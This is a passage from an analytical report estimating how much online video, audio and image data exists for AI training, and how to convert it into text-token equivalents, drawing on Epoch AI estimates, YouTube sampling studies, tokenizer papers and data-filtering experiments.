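Estimating TikTok's stock from this rate requires a guess about earlier years. Three to five years at the same rate would give 0.7 to 1.2 billion hours, or 30 to 50 per cent of YouTube's stock. This estimate is weak because it extrapolates from one day in April 2024. TikTok was smaller in its early years, and older posts have had longer to disappear.

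### Chinese and other platforms

Very little is known about the rest. In a 2025 article comparing X with YouTube, quoted by Zheng and colleagues, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy wrote that they knew of no published random samples of other platforms. Without such samples, any total is a guess for Facebook, Instagram or the large Chinese services, which include Douyin (TikTok's sister app in mainland China), Kuaishou and Bilibili.

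Epoch AI has tried to estimate the total amount of online video from YouTube's stock and its share of web traffic, which Epoch puts at 7 per cent. In one calculation, it divided YouTube's stock by this share, which gives a total about 14 times YouTube's stock. Starting from 9 trillion seconds on YouTube, the total would be almost 130 trillion seconds. But elsewhere Epoch used the same 7 per cent to argue that the total is not much greater than YouTube's stock alone.

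Traffic share supports neither conclusion, because traffic depends on what people watch, while a stock also includes what they don't. According to Omdia, the most popular 1 per cent of YouTube's videos account for 91 per cent of viewing time. If YouTube deleted the rest, it would lose most of its stock but might keep about nine-tenths of its traffic. A film service can also generate heavy traffic from a few thousand titles. Dividing by 7 per cent works only if every other site holds as much video relative to its traffic as YouTube does, and much web traffic doesn't involve video. Nor is a 7 per cent share a reason to think that YouTube holds most of the world's video, since other sites account for the remaining 93 per cent of traffic.

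Adding up platforms is crude, but it shows what each answer would require. For the total to be 14 times YouTube's, other sites would have to hold about 32 billion hours, or 27 to 46 times as much as TikTok. If Douyin, Kuaishou, Facebook and Instagram each held as much as TikTok, the six platforms together would hold 6 to 8.5 billion hours, or 22 to 31 trillion seconds. That is two to four times YouTube's stock, and most of it depends on an estimate of one day's posts on TikTok and an assumption about the other four platforms, whose owners publish no comparable figures.

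## Estimating the hours of speech, music and other audio

Most recorded sound online is in videos. YouTube alone has about 9 trillion seconds of video, most of it with a soundtrack. Podcasts and songs, the main kinds of audio that people publish without video, total about a twentieth of that. Any estimate of total audio therefore depends mainly on how it counts soundtracks.

### Counting each recording once

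Adding YouTube's hours to podcast hours counts some recordings twice. If a radio host films an hour-long interview, puts the film on YouTube and releases the sound as a podcast, the interview adds two hours to the total. The usual remedy is to count only audio published on its own and to include soundtracks in the video total.

Epoch AI's 2024 estimate left video soundtracks out of its audio total, reasoning that a video and its soundtrack are likely to be largely redundant. That is much less true of a lecture than of a slammed door, because a viewer can see a door slam but can make out few of a speaker's words from the pictures alone. Epoch also uses the same conversion rate for a second of video as for a single image, with no separate allowance for sound. The words spoken in YouTube videos therefore seem to be missing from both its video total and its audio total.

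Keeping separate figures for standalone audio and speech in soundtracks is safer than combining them. Standalone audio can be added to any video total, but soundtrack speech can be added only if that total covers pictures alone.

### Podcasts and songs

Epoch's figure for standalone audio starts with the 143 million episodes listed in the Podcast Index, an open directory of podcasts. At an average of 40 minutes each, they come to

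143 million × 40 × 60 ≈ 343 billion seconds,

which Epoch rounds to 350 billion. It adds 100 million songs on Spotify, which at four minutes each make 24 billion seconds. Together these come to about 370 billion seconds, yet Epoch puts all public, non-redundant audio at 500 billion to 1 trillion. That leaves 130 to 630 billion seconds with no stated source. Radio archives and amateur recordings could supply some of it, but Epoch gives no figures for them.

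The number of podcast episodes has grown since then. Podcast Industry Insights, which publishes statistics from the Podcast Index, counted 162.5 million episodes by May 2026, or 390 billion seconds at 40 minutes each. *Podcast Stats* (2026), from the podcast search engine Listen Notes, gives 192.9 million episodes in August 2026, or 463 billion seconds at the same length.

Old episodes probably explain part of the difference between the two counts. Podcasters publish through feeds, which are lists of episodes that an app or a crawler can read, and many feeds hold only a limited number. When a new episode pushes an old one off the list, the Podcast Index stops counting the old one. Listen Notes seems to lose episodes too, because its yearly figures for new episodes since 2014 add up to 255 million, 62 million more than its total. At 40 minutes each, those 255 million episodes would last 611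 billion seconds, but a developer starting today could probably not find them all.

The average episode length affects the total more than any of these other factors. Elsewhere in the same report, Epoch assumes that a podcast lasts ten minutes, not 40, which would reduce the total for the 162.5 million episodes to 98 billion seconds.

Songs are too short to change the total much. The music-data company Luminate counted about 200 million tracks on streaming services at the end of 2024, twice Epoch's figure. At four minutes each, they last 48 billion seconds. Even if the catalogue had grown to 300 million tracks by late 2026, it would last only 72 billion seconds. Assuming 40 minutes per podcast episode, music and podcasts together now come to between 440 and 540 billion seconds, or 120 to 150 million hours, which is around the bottom of Epoch's range.

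Some of those hours add less than they seem to:

- Many podcasters also post their episodes on YouTube. If half of all podcast hours were there as well, removing them would cut the podcast total by about 195 billion seconds. The same hours are only 2 per cent of YouTube's stock, so the overlap matters far more to an audio estimate than to a combined one.
- Some podcasts have no human speaker. Between August 2025 and August 2026, Listen Notes removed about 63,000 shows as AI-generated fakes, 26 per cent of all the new shows it found. Directories that don't screen for them may still count them, and Listen Notes can remove only the ones it recognises.
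- The text of an audiobook usually exists already. Listen Notes lists 5,665 feeds from LibriVox, whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud. These recordings can teach a model how speech sounds, but a transcript would only repeat a book that the text count already includes. LibriVox accounts for just 0.15 per cent of the podcasts listed, though commercial audiobooks raise the same problem.

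### How much of YouTube is talk

The random samples that researchers used to count YouTube's videos suggest that only about half contain recognisable speech or singing. The simplest estimate of speech on YouTube, about 2.5 billion hours, is therefore probably too high, because it assumes that every video contains talk.

McGrady and colleagues also coded some of the videos in their 2022 sample by hand to see how many were mainly music, video games or still images. Zuckerman says the team watched about a thousand. TechSpot, drawing on a BBC article, reports that 40 per cent of the sampled videos were music tracks with no voice-over. If that share comes from the thousand hand-coded videos, its sampling error is about three percentage points either way. If the 40 per cent figure is right, at most about 60 per cent of videos contain talk, although many of the music tracks include singing.

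Games are harder to classify. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*, a summary by the same research group, reports that nearly 30 per cent of the hand-coded videos were about video games. Uploaders had put fewer than 13 per cent of the full sample in YouTube's gaming category, probably because more than half of all videos stay in the default category, "People & Blogs". People Daily's *Hidden world beneath the shadows of YouTube’s algorithm*, a reprint of the BBC article, puts the share of videos of people playing games at almost 20 per cent, which excludes videos that only discuss games.

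Some game videos have only the sounds of the game, but others include a player's commentary or friends chatting over their microphones, and some may already be among the music tracks. The share of game videos therefore can't simply be subtracted from the 60 per cent.

Whether a video shows only a still image matters less when counting hours of audio. An hour-long video of one photograph is almost useless as video data, but its soundtrack may be a complete lecture or concert.

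Language detection gives a second estimate from a much larger sample. For their comparison of four languages, McGrady and colleagues ran the soundtracks of 246,381 random videos through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, which outputs the most likely language and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To decide which scores to trust, a speaker of each language checked 90 videos, ten at each level from 0.2 to 1.0. The team then chose the lowest level at which at least 75 per cent of the videos were mainly in the detected language and no more than 10 per cent were in another. The remaining checked videos had no audible language or were unclear.

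| Language | Videos detected | Minimum score | Videos that passed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92,851 | 0.8 | 33,772 | 36% |
| Hindi | 27,221 | 0.6 | 17,142 | 63% |
| Spanish | 12,127 | 0.6 | 10,446 | 86% |
| Russian | 9,921 | 0.8 | 7,031 | 71% |

Videos labelled English stand out because nearly two-thirds of them failed the test. McGrady and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: English has an unusual variety of accents and second-language speakers, and English songs often play in the background. Another possible reason is that Whisper defaults to English when it detects no language. In that case, many of the failures would be videos without speech.

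Across the four languages, 48 per cent of the videos passed, or 70 per cent excluding English. The remaining 104,000 videos in the sample were in other languages or had no language that Whisper could identify. If they passed at a rate between 48 and 70 per cent, 48 to 58 per cent of the whole sample would contain a language that Whisper could identify with reasonable confidence.

This range mistakenly counts songs as speech, because the checkers treated singing and speaking alike, and it misses real conversations in noisy rooms. Captions offer a rough check, since YouTube generates them automatically for many videos in which it recognises speech. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) reports that more than half of all videos have no caption data. Some of those contain speech that YouTube failed to recognise, but the figure again suggests that about half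 of videos contain speech.

Videos with speech don't seem to be much shorter than YouTube videos in general, so their share of hours is probably close to their share of videos. The mean length in the four language samples, weighted by the number of videos, is 517 seconds, compared with the 558 seconds that Zuckerman and McGrady give for all of YouTube in mid-2024.

Half of 2.5 billion hours is 1.25 billion, but people don't talk through every second of a video. If speech fills half of the running time, which is a guess, that leaves about 600 million hours of speech, or 2.3 trillion seconds. YouTube would still have almost six times as much speech as all the episodes in the Podcast Index.

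### Which languages people speak

Estimates of the English share of YouTube vary with the language-detection software. McGrady and colleagues put it at 20 per cent for late 2022, using a different language detector. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure later gave 32 per cent of the videos with a detectable language, and Zuckerman and McGrady give 28 per cent. In all three estimates, English is the most common language but most of YouTube is in other languages, whereas the English share of podcasts is much higher.

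| Language | Share of YouTube videos with a detectable language | Share of podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 32% | 61% |
| Hindi | 10.5% | 0.8% |
| Spanish | 8% | 10% |
| Portuguese | slightly under 8% | 6% |
| Arabic | just over 6% | 0.5% |

The podcast shares come from Listen Notes and are based on the number of shows, not episodes or hours. Even so, the gap for Hindi and Arabic is so wide that podcasts can't replace YouTube as a source of speech in those languages.

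Shares of videos also overstate the amount of Hindi. Hindi videos average about a third the length of Spanish or English ones, and more than half run 30 seconds or less. Multiplying each language's share in the table by its average video length gives Spanish more than twice as many hours as Hindi, although Hindi has more videos.

Smaller languages still have a lot of material. Zuckerman and McGrady estimate that about 20 languages each account for at least 1 per cent of YouTube, or 200 million videos. That many videos would last 31 million hours at the site's average length, or 11 million at the average for Hindi videos. Not all of that is speech, but it is far more than any open speech collection offers in a single language.

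### What developers have collected

Two of the largest open collections are YODAS and Granary. YODAS, which academic researchers released in 2023, consists of YouTube recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions. Granary, which the chip company NVIDIA released in 2025, combines several existing open collections, including YODAS, so adding their hours would count some recordings twice.

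Companies have disclosed larger private collections. OpenAI described the data for the first version of Whisper in 2022, and Google described the data for its Universal Speech Model, largely YouTube audio, in 2023. Xiaomi reported the largest collection, for its 2025 model MiMo-Audio.

| Collection | Hours | Languages | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| YODAS | over 500,000 | more than 100 | Open, Creative Commons |
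| Granary | about 1 million | 25, all European | Open |
| Whisper, first version | 680,000 | nearly 100 | Private |
| Universal Speech Model | 12 million | more than 300 | Private |
| MiMo-Audio | over 100 million | Not given | Private |

Granary's million hours are about 1 per cent of the podcast hours in the Podcast Index and 0.04 per cent of the hours on YouTube. Licences explain much of the gap, since an open collection can include only recordings its makers are allowed to share. Preparing the audio also takes work, because speech recognisers are usually trained on recordings matched with accurate text.

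Xiaomi's hundred million hours of audio is 360 billion seconds, or between 36 and 72 per cent of all the public, non-redundant audio that Epoch estimates exists. It is also nearly as long as every episode in the Podcast Index combined. Xiaomi is unlikely to have collected almost every podcast, so much of its audio probably came from video soundtracks or from sources that Epoch didn't itemise. A developer can already gather audio on the scale of Epoch's estimate, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much is available.

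### Private voice messages

The largest store of recorded speech may be one that no crawler can reach. Epoch writes that WhatsApp users send 7 billion voice notes a year, which it converts into 100 billion to 1 trillion seconds, or between 14 and 143 seconds per message. But when WhatsApp announced the figure of 7 billion in March 2022, it was for a single day. At 14 seconds each, the total is

7 billion × 365 × 14 ≈ 36 trillion seconds a year,

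about four times the length of everything on YouTube. Epoch's estimate of 1 to 10 trillion seconds over ten years is therefore much too low, even if people sent far fewer messages in the early years. Hardly any of this speech is available for training. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can play them, which means that even its owner, Meta, can't collect the recordings from its servers.

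## Converting images, video and audio into tokens

To compare images and recordings with text, forecasters have to decide how many text tokens each one equals. Published figures for a single image range from 2 tokens to more than 1,000, largely because they measure different things. Some count the tokens a model processes for the image, which determines how much computation the image requires. Others measure the data left after good compression. Whether images can make up for a shortage of text depends on how much a model learns from them about other things, which is much harder to measure.

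### How a picture becomes tokens

Most image tokenizers consist of an encoder, a codebook and a decoder, as Yu, Weber and colleagues explain in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (2024). The encoder, a neural network, divides the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, z. The codebook contains K other lists, c₁ to c_K. The tokenizer finds the entry closest to z and uses its position in the codebook as the token:

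token = the i that makes |z − cᵢ| smallest.

The decoder looks up these entries and rebuilds an approximate picture from them. Developers train the tokenizer to make the rebuilt pictures as close to the originals as possible.

Smaller patches keep more detail but produce more tokens. A 256 × 256 pixel image becomes 256 tokens if the patches are 16 pixels wide, 1,024 if they are 8 and 4,096 if they are 4.

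A grid of patches wastes tokens when neighbouring patches look alike, since ten patches of blue sky take ten tokens. Yu and colleagues built a tokenizer called TiTok that avoids this by giving the encoder 32 extra slots along with the patches. The encoder can fill these slots with information from anywhere in the image, and the tokenizer then keeps only the slots as its tokens. By a standard measure of reconstruction error, these 32 tokens preserve a 256 × 256 image about as well as an older tokenizer does with 256 tokens.

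Some models use no codebook. Many models that interpret images but don't generate them take the encoder's lists of numbers directly. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used no tokenizer and trained models to predict raw pixels one after another. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 pixels, and doubling its width and height quadruples that number.

### Allowing for the size of the codebook

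Image tokens and text tokens come from lists of different lengths, so one of each may not hold the same amount of data. Picking one entry from a list of K takes log₂(K) bits. For n image tokens, the usual adjustment is therefore

text-token equivalent = n × log₂(K) ÷ log₂(K_text),

where K_text is the number of entries in the text tokenizer's vocabulary. Epoch AI assumes 2¹⁶ entries, or 16 bits per text token. It applies the formula to TiTok, with a codebook of 2¹¹ entries, and to a 2023 tokenizer that turns an image into 256 tokens from a codebook of 2¹⁸:

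32 × 11 ÷ 16 = 22 text tokens

256 × 18 ÷ 16 = 288 text tokens, which Epoch rounds to 290.

Epoch's figure for the size of TiTok's codebook is slightly wrong. Yu and colleagues used 4,096 entries, or 2¹², in the final version, which gives 24 text tokens instead of 22. The difference hardly matters, because the size of the text vocabulary is just as uncertain. If it had 200,000 entries, a text token would hold 17.6 bits and the result would be 22. Epoch also describes TiTok's codebook as 70 per cent smaller than a typical text vocabulary, but by its own figures the codebook is 97 per cent smaller and each token holds about 70 per cent as many bits.

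The choice of tokenizer matters far more. Yu and colleagues list the token counts and codebook sizes of several tokenizers for 256 × 256 images, and the formula converts them as follows.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Codebook entries | Text-token equivalent | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taming-VQGAN, larger version | 1,024 | 16,384 | 896 | 1.14 |
| ViT-VQGAN | 1,024 | 8,192 | 832 | 1.28 |
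| RQ-VAE | 256 | 16,384 | 224 | 3.20 |
| MaskGIT-VQGAN | 256 | 1,024 | 160 | 2.28 |
| TiTok, 128 tokens | 128 | 4,096 | 96 | 1.71 |
| TiTok, 64 tokens | 64 | 4,096 | 48 | 1.70 |
| TiTok, 32 tokens | 32 | 4,096 | 24 | 2.21 |

The same picture can therefore count as 24 text tokens or 896. The error score in the last column (lower is better) compares the overall statistics of many rebuilt pictures with those of the originals, so a tokenizer can score well even if it alters a face or makes a sign unreadable.

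The smallest version of TiTok almost certainly loses such details. Its 32 tokens hold 32 × 12 = 384 bits, or 48 bytes, enough for 48 letters of plain text. The decoder has to fill in the rest from what it learned in training. It can do that for a photograph of a dog, but it can't recover the text of a photographed page with 2,000 letters. Yu and colleagues tested TiTok on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and doubled the number of tokens for 512 × 512 pixel images. A rate of 22 tokens therefore suits small, simple photographs better than the screenshots, charts and scanned documents that are also common on the web.

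### Video and sound

The simplest way to turn video into tokens is to treat it as a series of pictures:

tokens per second = frames per second × tokens per frame.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) used 256 tokens for each video frame of 64 × 64 pixels. At 24 frames a second, video of this size, about that of a large icon, would take 6,144 tokens a second.

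Developers can reduce the number of tokens by sampling fewer frames, often just one a second, but this loses whatever happens between those frames. They can also encode video in blocks that each cover the same patch in several successive frames, which keeps some record of the movement. If each block covers four frames, the 6,144 tokens become 1,536.

Audio tokenizers, known as neural codecs, work in much the same way. The encoder cuts the sound into short slices and matches each slice to one or more codebook entries. The data rate is

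bits per second = slices per second × codes per slice × log₂(K).

A codec with 75 slices a second, two codes per slice and 1,024 entries in each codebook produces 75 × 2 × 10 = 1,500 bits a second. Epoch AI reports that neural codecs can store sound at less than this rate and still compete with standard formats that use far more data. Dividing by 16 bits per text token gives

1,500 ÷ 16 ≈ 94 text tokens a second,

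or "under 100" in Epoch's report. A model would actually process 150 audio tokens a second in this example, because the formula converts stored data and does not count processing steps.

Villalobos and colleagues give the speed of speech as 100 to 160 words a minute, so at 0.8 words per token, a transcript of the same second would contain between 2 and 3.3 tokens. The codec's output is about 30 to 45 times larger because it also records the speaker's voice, tone and surroundings. These are useful for a model that has to speak, but a model that only needs the words could learn most of what it needs from the transcript.

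### What a picture reveals about its caption

Henighan and colleagues tried to measure how many words a picture is worth. They collected captioned images from the web, shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels, and cut or padded the captions to 128 tokens. They trained some models to predict the caption from the image, and others to predict the image from the caption.

To see how much the image helped with the caption, they compared the prediction error with the real image and with a blank one:

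shared information = error with a blank image − error with the real image.

They tested the other models in the same way with blank captions. A model trained only on complete pairs may handle a blank badly, which would exaggerate the benefit of the real image or caption. They therefore trained the models for another 10,000 steps on an even mixture of complete pairs and blanks. Without this extra training, the estimates were about twice as high.

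The result was about 8 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits). The best caption-writing models had an error of 2.6 nats per text token, or 3.4 per word, so

8 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 3 text tokens, and 8 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.4 words.

Henighan and colleagues concluded that a 32 × 32 image is worth only two to three words to their best models.

Epoch AI gives this as two to four text tokens. The experiment measured the information an image shares with its description, although Epoch AI describes it as the information the image adds. If a caption reads "my birthday", details in the picture such as balloons count only to the extent that they help a model guess those words.

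Henighan and colleagues also estimated that an image of this size contains 6,806 nats of information in total, or about 2,600 text tokens at 2.6 nats per token. The image is therefore equivalent to 3 text tokens if we count only the information it shares with its caption, or 2,600 if we count everything needed to reproduce its pixels.

The figure of 3 is best treated as a minimum because the images were tiny, much of the text had little to do with them, and the models were small by current standards. Larger models found more shared information, though the amount grew slowly with size. The paper is also unclear about which models the 8 nats came from. It first gives the figure for models that draw images from captions, then uses it for models that write captions, even though it reports that the drawing models found much more shared information. In theory the amount should be the same in both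 directions, so at least one set of models was missing some of it.

Better captions would share more information with their images. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports that an image generator's error falls in a regular way as captions describe more of the image. But the size of the effect depends on the model, the training and how the captions are scored, so the finding doesn't provide a general rate for converting between amounts of image data and text.

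### What compression measures

The codebook formula counts the space that tokens take up, which is more than the information in them. A text token takes 16 bits to store by Epoch's assumption, but the models of Henighan and colleagues needed only 2.6 nats, or 3.8 bits, to predict one, because the words before it give so much away. Image tokens are predictable too, though less so. The team encoded 64 × 64 images as 256 tokens from a codebook of 4,096 entries, and estimated that each image held 1,047 nats. The two methods give

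256 × 12 ÷ 16 = 192 text tokens by the codebook formula

1,047 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 400 text tokens by predicted information.

So the formula gives only about half as much. A finer tokenizer, which used 1,024 tokens for the same images, raised the estimate to 3,246 nats, or about 1,250 text tokens, because it preserved more detail.

An image's compressed size is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from it, and so to whether pictures can replace missing text. A photograph of gravel takes more data to store than a diagram of the water cycle because every stone has its own shape and shadow, but the diagram is much more likely to help a model answer a question.

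### What commercial models charge

Companies that sell access to their models publish token rates for images and audio, because customers pay by the token. These rates measure how much the model processes when a customer submits a file, but the companies may encode training data differently.

Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 1,120 tokens per image by default, with settings from 280 to 2,240, according to Google's *Media resolution*. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* divides an image into patches and multiplies their number by a factor that depends on the model. In OpenAI's example, a 1,024 × 1,024 image has 32 × 32 patches, and a factor of 1.2 gives 1,229 tokens. For its Claude models, Anthropic counts one token per patch of 28 × 28 pixels, counting partial patches at the edges as whole ones, so the same image takes 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens.

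| Models | Method | Tokens for a 1,024 × 1,024 image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 and 4 | Budget set by the user | 1,120 by default |
| GPT | Patches of 32 × 32 pixels, times 1.2 in this example | 1,229 |
| Claude | Patches of 28 × 28 pixels | 1,369 |

The three figures are each about 50 to 60 times Epoch AI's central rate of 22. Token counts per image can also go much higher. Anthropic's limit is 1,568 tokens per image on its standard tier and 4,784 on its high-resolution tier. On GPT-5.6, OpenAI's calculator gives 35,344 patches for a 6,000 × 6,000 image at its original size, which exceeds OpenAI's limit of 30,000. At the "high" setting, the same image shrinks to 2,500 patches, about a fourteenth as many.

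Gemini samples video at one frame a second and uses 70 tokens per frame by default, or 280 at high resolution. Sound adds 25 tokens a second, bringing the totals to 95 and 305, which Google's *Understand and count tokens* rounds to 100 and 300. Another part of the same page still gives the rates for older models, 263 tokens a second for video and 32 for audio. The GDELT Project's *Gemini 3 Flash* reports that a 30-minute news broadcast used 191,478 tokens at low resolution and 559,560 at high, or about 106 and 311 a second.

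Google also offers a mode in which the model loads only the frames, sound or transcript needed to answer a question. Google estimates that a one-hour lecture that takes 1.08 million tokens at high resolution might take 108,000 in this mode.

The number of tokens per image has risen in these products, although Epoch AI expected it to fall as tokenizers improved. Google used 258 tokens for any image before Gemini 2.0, less than a quarter of the present default, and Anthropic used to limit images to about 1,600. Compact tokenizers such as TiTok can reproduce the general look of a photograph with a few tokens, but customers also want models to read small text. That may explain the rise, since Google recommends its highest settings for operating a computer and for reading dense text in video. Video has fallen from 263 tokens a second to about 100, and sound from 32 to 25.

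### Epoch AI's range of 2 to 290

Epoch AI's 2024 report estimates that an image or a second of video is equivalent to between 2 and 290 text tokens, with a central guess of 22, and calls the range "extremely rough". The low end comes from Henighan and colleagues, the central figure from TiTok, and the high end from the 2023 tokenizer with the large codebook. Epoch also considered GPT-4o, for which OpenAI billed a 512 × 512 image as 255 tokens in June 2024, and Meta's Chameleon-34B, which uses 1,024 tokens for an image of that size. Epoch called Chameleon the most straightforward example but left it outside the range because the other evidence suggested lower figures.

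The two ends of this range measure different things. The 2 is an estimate of how much information a tiny image shares with its caption, while the 290 is the storage capacity of a set of codes. The true value of either quantity could lie far outside the range. Measured by storage capacity, the tokenizers that Yu and colleagues compared reach 896.

The earlier paper by Villalobos and colleagues has the same problem. They took about 3 tokens from Henighan and colleagues as the minimum and "hundreds" from common image encoders as the maximum, then used the geometric mean. With 300 as the maximum, this gives

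√(3 × 300) = 30 tokens per image.

The geometric mean here mixes two different quantities, shared information and processing steps. It would be a reasonable compromise if both numbers were rough estimates of the same quantity. The result also depends on which encoder supplies the maximum. Using Gemini's default of 1,120 would give 58.

Both works then apply the image rate to each second of video. The evidence on this is contradictory:

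- Epoch compares a high-resolution photograph of 2 megabytes with video at 1 gigabyte an hour, or 0.28 megabytes a second. It concludes only that a second of video holds less information than ten images. Its figures in fact imply about a seventh of one image, which would reduce 22 tokens to 3. The comparison is unfair to video, however, because such a photograph has many more pixels than a video frame.
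- Gemini spends 70 tokens on a video frame and 1,120 on a still image, so a sampled second gets a sixteenth as many tokens, not counting sound. Its older rates of 263 and 258 were almost equal, as Epoch assumes.
- The results of Henighan and colleagues point the other way. Their video tokens held about 1 nat each, compared with about 4 for the tokens of still images, so a clip of 16 frames held as much information as nearly four stills. The clips came from about 700,000 videos totalling 100 hours, which makes each video only half a second long. By this measure a second of video is worth several images, though much of the information may be camera shake and other noise.

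Counting a second of video as one image falls between these results, but none of them supports it directly.

The upper end of Epoch's separate allowance for speech in video is also too high. Epoch assumes 2 to 10 words a second, or 2 to 13 tokens. Ten words a second is 600 a minute, almost four times the top speed Villalobos and colleagues give for speech. They argue that if the useful part of a video is mostly the spoken words, 30 tokens a second is an upper limit, since speech cannot exceed 4 or 5 tokens a second. That argument works for a recorded lecture, but not for a video whose useful content is visual, such as a silent demonstration of how to tie a knot.

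The rates for sound and video are also inconsistent. Epoch counts up to 94 tokens for a second of sound alone, but only 22 for a second of video, which usually includes sound. Adding the two rates would give up to 116 tokens a second, about four-fifths of them from the soundtrack.

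## Discounting for quality and adding up the total

A raw token total counts a blurred advertisement the same as a clear photograph of a rare plant. The effective stock depends on how much of the data developers would keep and how many times they could usefully train on it. Experiments with images give some guidance on both, but there is much less evidence for video.

### How much image data survives filtering

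Gadre and colleagues designed the DataComp competition to isolate the effect of filtering. At the largest scale, every entrant starts from the 12.8 billion image-text pairs in CommonPool and trains the same CLIP model on 12.8 billion samples, counting repeats, so an entrant who keeps half the pool trains on each pair twice. The organisers then score the model on 38 sets of test pictures without further training. The organisers also tried several filters of their own.

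| Filter | Pairs kept (billion) | Share of pool | Passes | ImageNet accuracy | Average score, 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 100% | 1 | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION's rule for English pairs | 1.3 | 10% | 10 | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Best 30% by caption score | 3.8 | 30% | 3.4 | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Caption score and likeness to ImageNet | 1.4 | 11% | 9 | 79.2% | 66.3% |

The best model was trained on 11 per cent of the pool. If developers kept 11 to 30 per cent of the roughly 29 billion captioned images they could have downloaded through Common Crawl, they would have 3 to 9 billion.

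The winning filter had an advantage on ImageNet, however, because it sorted the pictures into 100,000 groups by appearance and kept the groups closest to ImageNet's training photographs. The average over all 38 tests also rose, but by less. On tests of matching pictures to captions, LAION's rule scored higher, at 62.0 against 60.8.

Gadre and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the pool. Larger subsets were always better, but performance fell only slightly until a small fraction of the pool remained. A second pass over half the images was therefore almost as useful as a first pass over the other half. Selecting by caption score worked best when they kept about 30 per cent, because a stricter limit left too few images and a looser one let in too many bad ones.

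These percentages don't carry over to other amounts of data or training. The winning filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 17.2 percentage points with a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, but by 6.9 points with a pool ten times that size. With only 12.8 million pairs, it did worse than keeping the best 30 per cent. Goyal, Maini and colleagues argue in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that developers must consider how much computation they have when choosing a filter. Longer training repeats a small dataset more often, and eventually new pictures of lower quality help more than another pass over the best ones.

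### What a hundred billion images add

Google's experiment with WebLI-100B directly tested the value of new images. Wang and colleagues drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from the full 100 billion. They trained each model on 100 billion samples, which meant 100 passes over the smallest set, ten over the middle one and one over the full set. The table gives the error rates of their biggest model.

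| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in an ImageNet photograph | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Finding the caption of a COCO photograph | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Placing a household photograph from Dollar Street | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Placing a photograph from GeoDE by country | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |

The first two rows come from a group of established tests that Wang and colleagues call Western-centric. Across that group, increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.9). Errors in naming bird species fell from 39.1 to 36.3 per cent, but errors on Caltech 101, a set of pictures of everyday objects, rose from 6.0 to 8.9 per cent. The last two rows are tests of whether a model can tell where in the world a picture comes from. On these and other tests of cultural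 diversity, the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

Rare languages also gained more than common ones. Telugu makes up 0.036 per cent of the collection, or 3.6 million pairs in the 10-billion set and 36 million in the full one. Maori makes up 0.001 per cent, or 100,000 pairs in the smaller set and 1 million in the full one. A tenth of the data is enough to learn what a dog looks like, but it may contain very few pictures of a particular dance or dish.

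The value of repetition to the effective stock therefore depends on the subject. Ten passes over 10 billion pairs were as good as 100 billion new pairs on the established tests, but 100 passes over 1 billion were clearly worse. On the cultural tests, even ten passes did worse than new pairs. Repetition still helped with scarce material. When Wang and colleagues repeated the pairs in seven rare languages until each language made up 1 per cent of training, results in those languages improved a lot, while results in the others became slightly worse.

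The team used CLIP to select 5 billion English image-text pairs and compared them with 5 billion unfiltered English pairs. Models trained on the filtered pairs did better on the established tests but worse on cultural diversity. A filter that discards 90 per cent of the images may therefore remove much of the diversity that makes a larger collection worth having.

The experiment doesn't show that images stop being useful at 10 billion. The models had at most about 600 million parameters and were trained on 224 × 224 pixel images, only to match them with captions. Wang and colleagues doubt that model size was the limit, since the same models kept improving on the cultural tests. They also attached some of the trained image encoders to PaliGemma, a model that gives written answers to questions about images. The larger collection brought no consistent gain there. With the encoder kept fixed,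 average scores were 73.6, 72.7 and 73.9 for the three collection sizes. This test is closer to what forecasters care about, and its result is not encouraging for the idea that more web images lead to better general models.

### Removing near-duplicates

Comparing files finds exact copies but misses near-duplicates, such as ten photographs of the Eiffel Tower taken from the same spot. To find those, developers use semantic deduplication, which compares what the pictures show. Abbas and colleagues published one such method, SemDeDup, in 2023. It uses a trained model to turn each image into a list of numbers, groups similar lists into clusters, and removes any image too close to another in its cluster.

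*Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) reports that SemDeDup works best on LAION data when it keeps 60 to 80 per cent. The paper kept 63 per cent of a 440-million-image part of LAION, or about 277 million images, and 80 per cent of a DataComp pool. The similarity limit was set by hand to reach the desired size, so these figures show how much pruning is useful, not how many duplicates the web contains.

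NVIDIA used a similar method on video, described in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). The company grouped its videos into 10,000 clusters, compared those within each cluster and kept only the highest-resolution copy of any that matched. This removed about 30 per cent of the training data, on top of what earlier filters had rejected.

A larger collection would probably lose more to duplication. In a collection ten times as large, each item has about ten times as many others it could match, so there are about 100 times as many possible matching pairs. The loss may also be greater for more capable models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that, for text, two documents that say the same thing in different words have increasingly similar effects on training as models become more capable. If images behave the same way, a discount measured on today's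 models is too small for the models of 2030.

### Adding up

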